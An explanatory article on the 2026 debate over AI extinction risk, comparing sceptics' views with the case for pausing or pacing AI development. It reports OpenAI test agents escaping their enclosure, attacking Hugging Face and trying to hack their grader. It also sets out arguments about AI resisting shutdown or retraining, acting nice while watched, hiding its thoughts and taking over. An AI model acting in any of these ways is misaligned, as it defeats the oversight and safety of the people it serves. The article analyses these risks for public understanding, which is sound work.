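# Is AI overhyped, and are people the greater danger? The sceptics' arguments and the case for pausing AI

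## What the dispute is about and who takes part

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now build agents, programs that carry out long tasks without constant supervision, and they expect to build far more capable ones soon. Some researchers, including several who build these systems, believe that AI more capable than people could kill everyone, and some want governments to pause, ban or slow its development. Others believe that AI is overhyped, that people are a greater danger to themselves than AI is, or that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Specialists have argued about this for more than a decade. The general public joined the argument in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation post drew more than 100 million views.

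### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would pose one, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. In the dispute over AI, the phrase mostly means extinction. A catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, usually a tenth or more in forecasting studies, but from which humanity can recover. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but it would fall far short of extinction because billions would survive. Extinction would require a cause that reached everyone on every continent and island.

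Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. It would outdo the best scientists, engineers, generals and negotiators at their own work, whereas a chess program beats people only at chess. Journalists often use the word more loosely. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, for instance, defines it as the point at which AI's capabilities exceed human intelligence, without specifying how many capabilities or by how much.

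Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with the help of AI, as when a terrorist group gets a chatbot to help it design a virus. Misalignment is a state in which an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The best-known example comes from July 2026. During a test, agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of their closed environment, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, points out that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. (Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the maker of the Claude models.)

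Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, reads the incident differently. He says that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their enclosures were "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Leaky enclosures explain how the agents got out better than they explain why the agents attacked things unrelated to their task. The break-in also fits the definition of misalignment because OpenAI did not intend it, even if careless engineers deserve all the blame.

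Misaligned AI can cause harm even if nobody intends it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and later won a Nobel prize, explains this through subgoals, the intermediate aims a system sets itself while pursuing the goal it was given. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that Hinton thinks AI may arrive at subgoals that "cause it to want to get rid of people".

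Two proposed remedies, pausing and pacing, are also easy to confuse. Pausing means halting the training of the most capable AI systems, either temporarily or until developers can show that the systems are safe. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. For example, a company would be pacing if it went on training but spent an extra six months on safety tests before the next big step.

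### Four questions that people run together

Much of the shouting comes from people who answer different questions. There are at least four:

1. How capable is AI, now and in the next few years?
2. How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction?
3. How does that danger compare with others, such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change?
4. What should governments and companies do?

An answer to one of these questions does little to settle the next. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has criticised AI companies for years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he grants that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he rejects the extinction scenario because nobody has shown him how motive and superintelligence together would lead to everyone's death. He therefore gives a fairly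 high answer to the first question, over the long run, and a low one to the second.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), is on the other side of the dispute. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, yet City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that he considers the risk from current models low. He worries about a superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. A list of current models' mistakes or successes is therefore not enough to refute his estimate or to justify it.

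Answering the third question also requires estimates of the other dangers. Someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at one in a hundred could still rank it first if they thought that even a nuclear war would leave survivors. Someone else could accept the same figure but worry more about war, because their main concern is the deaths that are most likely in the next ten years.

People with opposite views of the danger sometimes agree on the fourth question, while allies disagree. Marcus thinks the extinction scenario is absurd but wants more regulation. Amodei thinks the dangers are serious but opposes giving up on the technology, since that would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian governments.

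The percentages quoted in the debate, which insiders call "p(doom)", mix the questions further. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several: 10% to 20% from Hinton, as much as 20% from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and 25% from Amodei. But Hinton's figure is for extinction, while Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Hubinger's has a ten-year limit and the others, as Axios gives them, have none. Nobody derived any of these numbers from past cases, because there are none. People outside the laboratories hear "10%" as they would hear it about the chance of an aeroplane crashing, but Axios suggests that inside a laboratory it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

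### September 2026

The warnings were years old by then. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and in 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI companies and their employees had also begun to voice concern. The Times of Israel reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to help pace automated AI development, that Anthropic called in early June 2026 for development to be slowed or suspended, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily.

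On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his charge against both companies: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under, though not fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and argued that private companies should not decide on this alone. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he also answered the third question: "No other human activity poses this level of danger."

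Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct, gave his own estimate of more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, found senior employees generally more worried than junior ones. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same Wednesday, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

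Also on 9 September, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", according to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Hinton's fuller answer was more hesitant than the clip. He said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, though he thought it silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Business Insider. He had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thought it might come within ten.

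On Saturday 12 September Amodei published his essay, with a plan for pacing the most advanced AI. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", which people who heard only of a "slowdown" could easily miss. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his two chief rivals replied within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. The heads of three competing companies had now asked for slower progress, but none had asked for a halt.

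The sceptics had started answering before that. On 10 September Marcus published his piece, and a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". After Amodei's essay, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic. On 13 September President Donald Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising things "that won't happen". The next day Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected from the left that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. Hinton addressed a briefing for senators at the Capitol on 16 September. The same day Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks, until recently the White House's "AI czar", had suggested that somebody "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

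The evidence suggests that Coxon was not staging a stunt. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money by going. Marcus disagrees with Coxon's conclusion but defends him against what Marcus calls lies about his career and an unsupported claim that he is a Democratic operative. Hubinger's motives are harder to judge because he still works at Anthropic, which was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, but saying "we have no plan" would be an odd way to attract investors. None of this makes the two men right about extinction. Marcus sensibly argues that Coxon can testify to what people at these companies believe but has no special authority on how the world outside them works.

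### The groups

Critics of the industry want to talk about companies' power and the faulty systems already in use. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award, thinks claims of existential risk are overblown and offer a route to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that bind it (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026). The linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington has objected to how news outlets decide who counts as an expert.

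Technical sceptics doubt either that AI is as capable as claimed or that clever machines would lead to human extinction. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now at his own company, AMI Labs, told Forlini that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he calls the recent incidents with agents "totally preventable". Marcus is much more worried about the near future. By early October he expected AI to cause deaths and said self-regulation by the companies was insufficient, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

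People who see AI as a "normal technology", mainly the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think it will transform society, but only as fast as institutions adapt, as happened with electricity.

Opponents of regulation fear that strict rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. Sacks has warned against "an FDA for AI", an agency that would have to approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, and puts the American lead at only six to nine months (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). But *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies they could slow down voluntarily, with product liability, the duty to pay for harm a product does, to restrain them.

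Some safety researchers take the danger seriously but do not seek a pause. They try to make AI systems controllable while development continues, and many of them work at AI companies. This group includes supporters of pacing and, judging by his stated views, Amodei, although he also runs a company with a great deal to gain from whatever rules emerge.

Advocates of a pause or a ban think this is not enough. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on it.

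Many people don't fit neatly into any of these groups. The security specialists in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* want tighter oversight because of incidents that have already happened, but see no cause for panic. The sceptics disagree about whether the warnings help the companies that issue them. Marcus believes investors give billions more each time somebody warns that AI will kill everyone. LeCun calls the same message "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

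## The case for pausing AI development

People who want a pause worry mostly about AI systems that do not exist yet. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, Soares and Yudkowsky answer "No" and explain that they are concerned about forthcoming advances. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe two ways such advances could lead to extinction. The first is misuse or accidents, such as the release of a pathogen deadlier than any in nature. The second is misalignment, which is the main basis of the case for a pause.

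### From the wrong goals to extinction

The argument starts with the difficulty of telling a machine what people want. Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, often cites King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found he could not eat.

*The Problem*, a long statement of the argument by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, says that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. A chatbot might therefore understand what Midas really wanted without having the goal of providing it. MIRI worries less about choosing a bad goal (the outer alignment problem) than about getting any chosen goal into a system at all (the inner alignment problem). Engineers write the procedure that trains a neural network, but training produces the network's inner workings, and nobody can yet reliably tell from them what goal the network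 has.

MIRI's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection shaped people only to pass on their genes, yet they ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served that end well until junk food appeared. MIRI similarly expects training to give an AI system rough stand-ins for the intended goal, which would work tolerably at first and fail once the system became much more capable. The analogy is loose because training is much less random than natural selection, as MIRI itself grants. Developers can also test a model and retrain it, which has no counterpart in evolution.

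An AI system with odd goals is dangerous only if it acts on them, and MIRI argues that companies are trying to build systems that do pursue goals, because long projects require it. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has no feelings about winning, but it keeps playing to win and changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them. An AI that could run an engineering project for a year would need the same persistence.

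*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, a claim it calls the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A brilliant planner could, in principle, care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. If the thesis is right, a sufficiently intelligent system would not necessarily see that killing people is wrong. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, however, has said that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The thesis shows that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals, but not that dangerous goals are likely. The case for that has to come from the way companies train AI.

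Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, generalises Hinton's point about subgoals. Some intermediate aims would help an agent to achieve a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to adopt them. The sand counter has a reason to preserve itself, because it cannot count if somebody switches it off. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a system with a new goal would leave the sand uncounted, and a reason to acquire more computers, because they would speed up the work. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. He also writes that an agent would care about its survival "to some degree", which leaves open how far it would go to survive.

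Such a system would be only a nuisance if it were about as capable as its makers. The argument therefore depends on AI becoming much more capable than people, and the usual reason for expecting this is the recursive self-improvement that worries Hubinger, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. MIRI adds that hardware does not have biology's limits. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a company can often add computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of the board game Go to beating every human player.

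MIRI imagines a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people and never sleep. It estimates that they would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week. That overstates the case, because thinking faster does not make experiments run equally fast. MIRI partly concedes this, noting that a car a hundred times faster would not let anyone shop for groceries a hundred times faster. It expects fast thinkers to avoid the delay by using simulations and by experimenting on very small machines or microbes, which gives quick results.

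Some researchers believe AI is already speeding up its own development. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, cites the independent evaluation group METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. He considers it substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away.

If developers then notice that a very capable system has the wrong goal, they will want to switch it off or retrain it. By the reasoning about subgoals, the system has grounds to prevent both. It may also behave well until it no longer has to. MIRI compares a safety test to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse real power. Even people who aren't very clever can "lay low and act nice" when they know they are being watched.

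On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described how people could die without any malice from AI, as a side effect of very smart systems "rearranging the world for their own weird purposes". MIRI gives three specific reasons to expect that a superintelligence would cause human extinction rather than leave people alone. People depend on land, air, water and sunlight that it could use for something else. People might also build a second superintelligence that would compete with it. And an industry that expanded at machine speed could produce enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

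Economists may reply that, by Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even a superior party gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars.

The weakest step in this argument is the inference that machines that think better than people would win against them. Russell compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines will one day make the better moves. But chess players start with equal pieces, while people start with all the power stations, factories and armies. MIRI's best reply is that people will give AI access, because an AI buried in the ground without a network connection would be of no use to anyone.

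The last step makes the others much more alarming. If developers could recover from a failed attempt, they could correct wrong goals, hidden motives and even some resistance by trial and error. Engineers usually make a technology safe this way, by watching it fail and fixing it, and AI companies do the same. But the real test of their methods would come when a system first had a chance to take over. Developers would have tried those methods only on weaker systems, and if the methods failed, nobody would be left to learn from the failure. MIRI calls this having to solve the problem on the "first critical try".

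### The short form

The whole argument fits into two premises:

1. AI will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI becomes extremely powerful, it will destroy humanity.

If both premises are true, AI will destroy humanity. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Neither premise needs to be certain to cause concern. Someone who is 80% sure of the first and 10% sure of the second should still put the danger at 8%.

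Most people who worry about AI would not accept the second premise as it stands, because they think powerful AI might be made safe. Even MIRI ties its prediction to the field's current understanding and methods, and believes that safe superintelligence is possible in principle. This possibility matters to the case for a pause, because if powerful AI were bound to arrive and kill everyone whatever people did, a pause would only delay it.

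### From a real danger to a pause

Even if the danger is real, the case for a pause depends on three more premises: safety work lags behind AI's capabilities, the gap will not close by itself, and a delay would provide useful time.

The companies have supplied some of the best evidence on the first point. When OpenAI set up a team to align superintelligence in July 2023, it acknowledged that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". It disbanded the team ten months later. More recently, in September 2026, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Soares told Kaste, in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, that he had spent about ten years trying to work out how to make AI go well, and that it had been "going poorly". He has since given up on the technical problem.

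Competition is the obvious reason to doubt that the gap will close without intervention. MIRI points out that if a cautious company stops, an incautious one can carry on. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave another reason when Reed interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* in June 2026. When an experiment to make AI more capable produces a weak model, the developers notice and try again. They might not be able to correct mistakes in safety research as reliably, because a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

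The gap could most plausibly close on its own if AI did the safety research too. MIRI considers that unsound because people would be trusting unaligned systems to align their successors. Irving is more hopeful. His new non-profit, Resolution, plans to automate much of its mathematical work on alignment, partly because computers can check proofs.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is, and capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A pause is the bluntest kind of capability restraint, and the case for it grows stronger the less people trust the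 other two abilities.

Advocates disagree about how long a pause would need to be. Irving thinks that even a few months, just before a company trains a dangerous model, would let it move staff and computers from capabilities to safety. The company could also use safer training methods that are two to ten times slower, which no company would choose in the middle of a race. MIRI thinks that the work could take several generations of researchers, and that a well-funded crash programme would probably fail because too few people can tell a good solution from a fatal one. If MIRI is right, a six-month pause would achieve very little, and only a halt lasting decades would help. The claim that delay would give researchers useful time therefore needs separate evidence for short and long pauses.

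### What advocates have asked for

The best-known call for a pause is an open letter published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from technology, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reports that the pause was to last "at least six months" and that Musk signed the letter. Other signatories included Russell, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, and Marcus, who signed despite his doubts about extinction. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the signatories were asking for too little. No leading laboratory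 paused, and Musk founded his own AI company that year.

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement in May 2023. The Statement on AI Risk is a single 22-word sentence. It calls on the world to make it "a global priority" to lower the chance that AI causes human extinction, and it puts this danger alongside nuclear war and pandemics. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the three most cited living scientists in AI, as well as Altman and Amodei. They could all sign because the sentence commits nobody to any particular action. It shows that leading researchers and executives feared extinction from AI, but not that they supported a pause.

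PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, has a far more detailed plan. In its October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) wanted developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 until they had learned to make such systems safe and democracies could control them. The pause would cover any model that has more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or is expected by its developers to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Narrow systems, such as those for detecting cancer in scans, would be exempt. Every member of the United Nations would sign a treaty, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and the release of new models. The group wants individual countries, above all the United States, to begin at once, but it doubts that any country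 or company would pause for long unless the others did too.

By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) was calling for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems" and had dropped the comparison with GPT-4 from its headline demand. The older wording was already awkward because companies had released models more powerful than GPT-4, and a pause on new training would not remove them.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would kill everyone whether a democracy or a dictatorship built it, because neither would control it. A country therefore gains nothing by getting there first. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher argued that if superintelligence anywhere threatens people everywhere, a treaty to stop it has to cover the whole world. The book has admirers well outside the AI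 field. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among them.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, is stricter than PauseAI's plan. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of PauseAI's figure, and require developers to report anything above 10^22 in advance. Anyone who owned more than 16 AI chips of the standard of Nvidia's H100 would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An international agency could allow exceptions, such as for medical AI or self-driving cars, if its director-general judged them safe and two thirds of a 15-member council agreed. The limits are so low because nobody knows how much further progress would produce a superintelligence.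 The drafters admit that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are best guesses.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is a sensible way to say what a treaty is meant to prevent, but it assumes by definition that a superintelligence would be able to destroy humanity, which is disputed. It also remains open whether anyone can build such a system and whether it would use that ability.

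In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to Barack Obama. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one. Miotti (2026) made a similar demand in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

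The proposals differ most in what would bring the halt to an end:

| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months pass and developers are confident that they can manage the risks |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Nothing | Not applicable |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | Training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developers can guarantee safety, under strong democratic control |
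| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Work towards superintelligence, including all large training runs | At minimum, scientists agree that superintelligence would not destroy humanity, according to MIRI |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |

Between 2023 and 2025, advocates moved from requesting a pause of some months to requesting one that lasts until superintelligence is shown to be safe. The later request suits their argument better, since six months may not be long enough, but it also makes the pause open-ended. Hinton and LeCun disagree today on whether there is a serious danger, so a consensus that superintelligence is safe could take a very long time, and the Statement on Superintelligence does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached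 one. PauseAI openly accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, and that in that case nobody should ever train such systems.

### Geoffrey Irving's coin flip

Irving is a different kind of advocate from Yudkowsky. He has worked on safety at OpenAI, at DeepMind and in the British government, and he thinks the companies' plans could work. Yet in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (*TIME*, 3 October 2026), Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and called for a pause now. He believes that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

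Irving argues that a superintelligent system would need only four skills to kill everyone. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), these are hacking, to take over computers and move between them; persuasion, to get people to act for it; hiding its thoughts; and planning and coordination among many agents. Irving adds that these skills are very close to abilities that companies deliberately train for. His account requires fewer assumptions than one that depends on unknown technology, but it leaves out how exactly the killing would happen.

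His deeper reason is that he doubts the evidence for current safety methods. He told Reed that the leading companies all rely on some mixture of three methods: training models to have a good character, getting models to help supervise one another, and watching closely for bad behaviour. But the companies have tested these methods only on models that remain below human level in important respects, and Irving expects a "phase shift" when models become better than the people who supervise them. Irving says that when he and Amodei discussed this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, Amodei took the opposite view, that a model trained on good behaviour would still behave well when scaled up.

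Irving's example comes from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things, which it did fairly well. Then they taught it to write poetry. It still answered questions without racism, but it would readily write horribly racist poems, because the restraint had not carried over to the new task. Irving allows that generalisation may improve as models do, but he doesn't want to bet everyone's life on it. Sparrow is weak evidence about superintelligence because it is a small, old model. The optimists face the same problem when they cite good behaviour in today's models, which are also below human level.

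Irving says that his 50% figure isn't meant to be precise and that it reflects basic disputes nobody has resolved. But ignorance alone can't justify choosing 50% over 5%. MIRI warns against this mistake when it compares optimists to someone who reasons that a lottery ticket either wins or loses, so the chance of winning must be half. The warning also applies to Irving's figure if unresolved disputes are his only basis for it. His case for acting, however, does not depend on the figure. He needs only to show that there is a substantial chance of disaster and good reason to think that decisive evidence will come too late.

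He is also unusually frank about the drawbacks of a pause, which would give up stronger models that could do more things, better and more cheaply. But he thinks people have barely learned to use the models they already have, so the benefits would keep growing even if companies stopped training new ones for ten years. He wants governments to pursue several measures at once: defences against cyber and biological attacks, which any country can build alone; short pauses before especially dangerous training runs; and, if possible, a treaty for a longer slowdown. He says fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown if they agreed to one. They are the heads of the laboratories, a few national leaders and perhaps some people in China.

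### Which premises the sceptics reject

People who call AI overhyped reject the first of the two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful, though many reject it only for the near future. Someone who expects superintelligence in fifty years could accept the rest of the argument and still see no reason to pause now. Supporters of the normal technology view expect AI to become very capable, but they deny that it could outpace people quickly.

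The human frailty argument is that AI is dangerous only through human failings. Its proponents accept that people may misuse AI or build it carelessly, but deny that AI would come to threaten people through goals of its own. LeCun's reading of the Hugging Face break-in is an example, since he blames the engineers who designed the enclosures. Marcus makes part of the same argument when he complains that nobody has shown him how a superintelligence would acquire a motive to kill everyone.

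The checkpoints argument challenges the claim that there may be no second attempt. If a dangerous system must pass through several stages before it can do lasting harm, and people can see and stop it at any of them, then wrong goals become an engineering problem like others. This would undermine the case for a pause even if all the claims about goals and subgoals were true.

The distraction argument, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, is that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from the harms AI causes today. The argument is unusual because it could be true even if AI were going to kill everyone. It bears on whether campaigners and lawmakers should spend their limited time on a pause.

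Opponents of regulation who fear China, such as Sacks, mostly dispute that a delay would provide useful time. They argue that if American companies stop and Chinese ones do not, the delay helps a rival. Advocates of a pause propose a worldwide treaty in response, which would work only if governments could agree on one and check that others comply.

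## The case that AI is overhyped, and the record so far

People who call AI overhyped may mean any of four things:

1. Today's AI systems are less able than their makers advertise.
2. The current way of building AI will level off well short of superintelligence.
3. AI will change work and economic growth slowly, however able it becomes.
4. Investors are paying more for AI companies than the companies will earn back.

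Only the second claim contradicts the premise that AI will become extremely powerful. Many people believe all four, but each could be true without the others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, for example, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but society to change slowly. An investor could believe in superintelligence and still sell all her AI shares because she expected competition to wipe out the profits. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a more extreme group, who think AI is "not just overhyped but practically useless".

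### The record of predictions

The history of AI supports the sceptics, or did until recently. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the field's name to a 1955 grant proposal for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College. She says it was a marketing term even then, because the proposers needed a label that would tie together their diverse problems and appeal to a funder. In 1957 two of the field's founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Governments cut the field's funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, when results fell short of the promises.

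Famous people's predictions about AI have continued to miss their deadlines. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve well-known predictions, five of which had reached their deadlines by August 2026. Four were wrong: Hinton's, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fifth, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, was correct.

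Benjamin Todd, who writes about advanced AI, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He reviewed 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, members of the public, himself and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were generally the only ones who overestimated it, and only slightly.

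| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
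| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently in September 2026 |
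| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But many of these numbers come from a forecasting panel whose members recorded their estimates beforehand, and Todd's own forecasts were mostly too low as well. A bigger limitation is that most of the questions concern test scores and sales. The forecasters correctly predicted that the wider economy would carry on much as before.

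The two scorecards are compatible. The Ledger covers the most prominent public predictions, which tend to be the most extravagant, and it counts a prediction as wrong whether it comes true a year late or never. Todd's rule of thumb, which fits both scorecards, is that things company leaders said would happen in six months mostly happened in six to eighteen. That suggests adding a year to a chief executive's forecast rather than ignoring it. Anyone who assumed in early 2025, based on the field's older record, that AI always disappoints would have made poor predictions.

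### Present systems and their advertising

Bender first objects to the word "AI", which she says has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use it for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, transcribe speech and write text, and for systems that supposedly tell from a photograph whether somebody is a criminal. The shared label makes these look like one technology, so the success of one program makes the others seem more credible. A hospital manager who has read that AI can predict protein structures may trust a transcription program that works quite differently and gets drug names wrong.

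Her second objection applies to chatbots in particular. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and two colleagues argued that a language model strings words together according to how they tend to occur, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, still use the term "synthetic text extruding machines". They accept that people have real unmet needs, such as for health advice, but deny that this makes a chatbot a good way to meet them.

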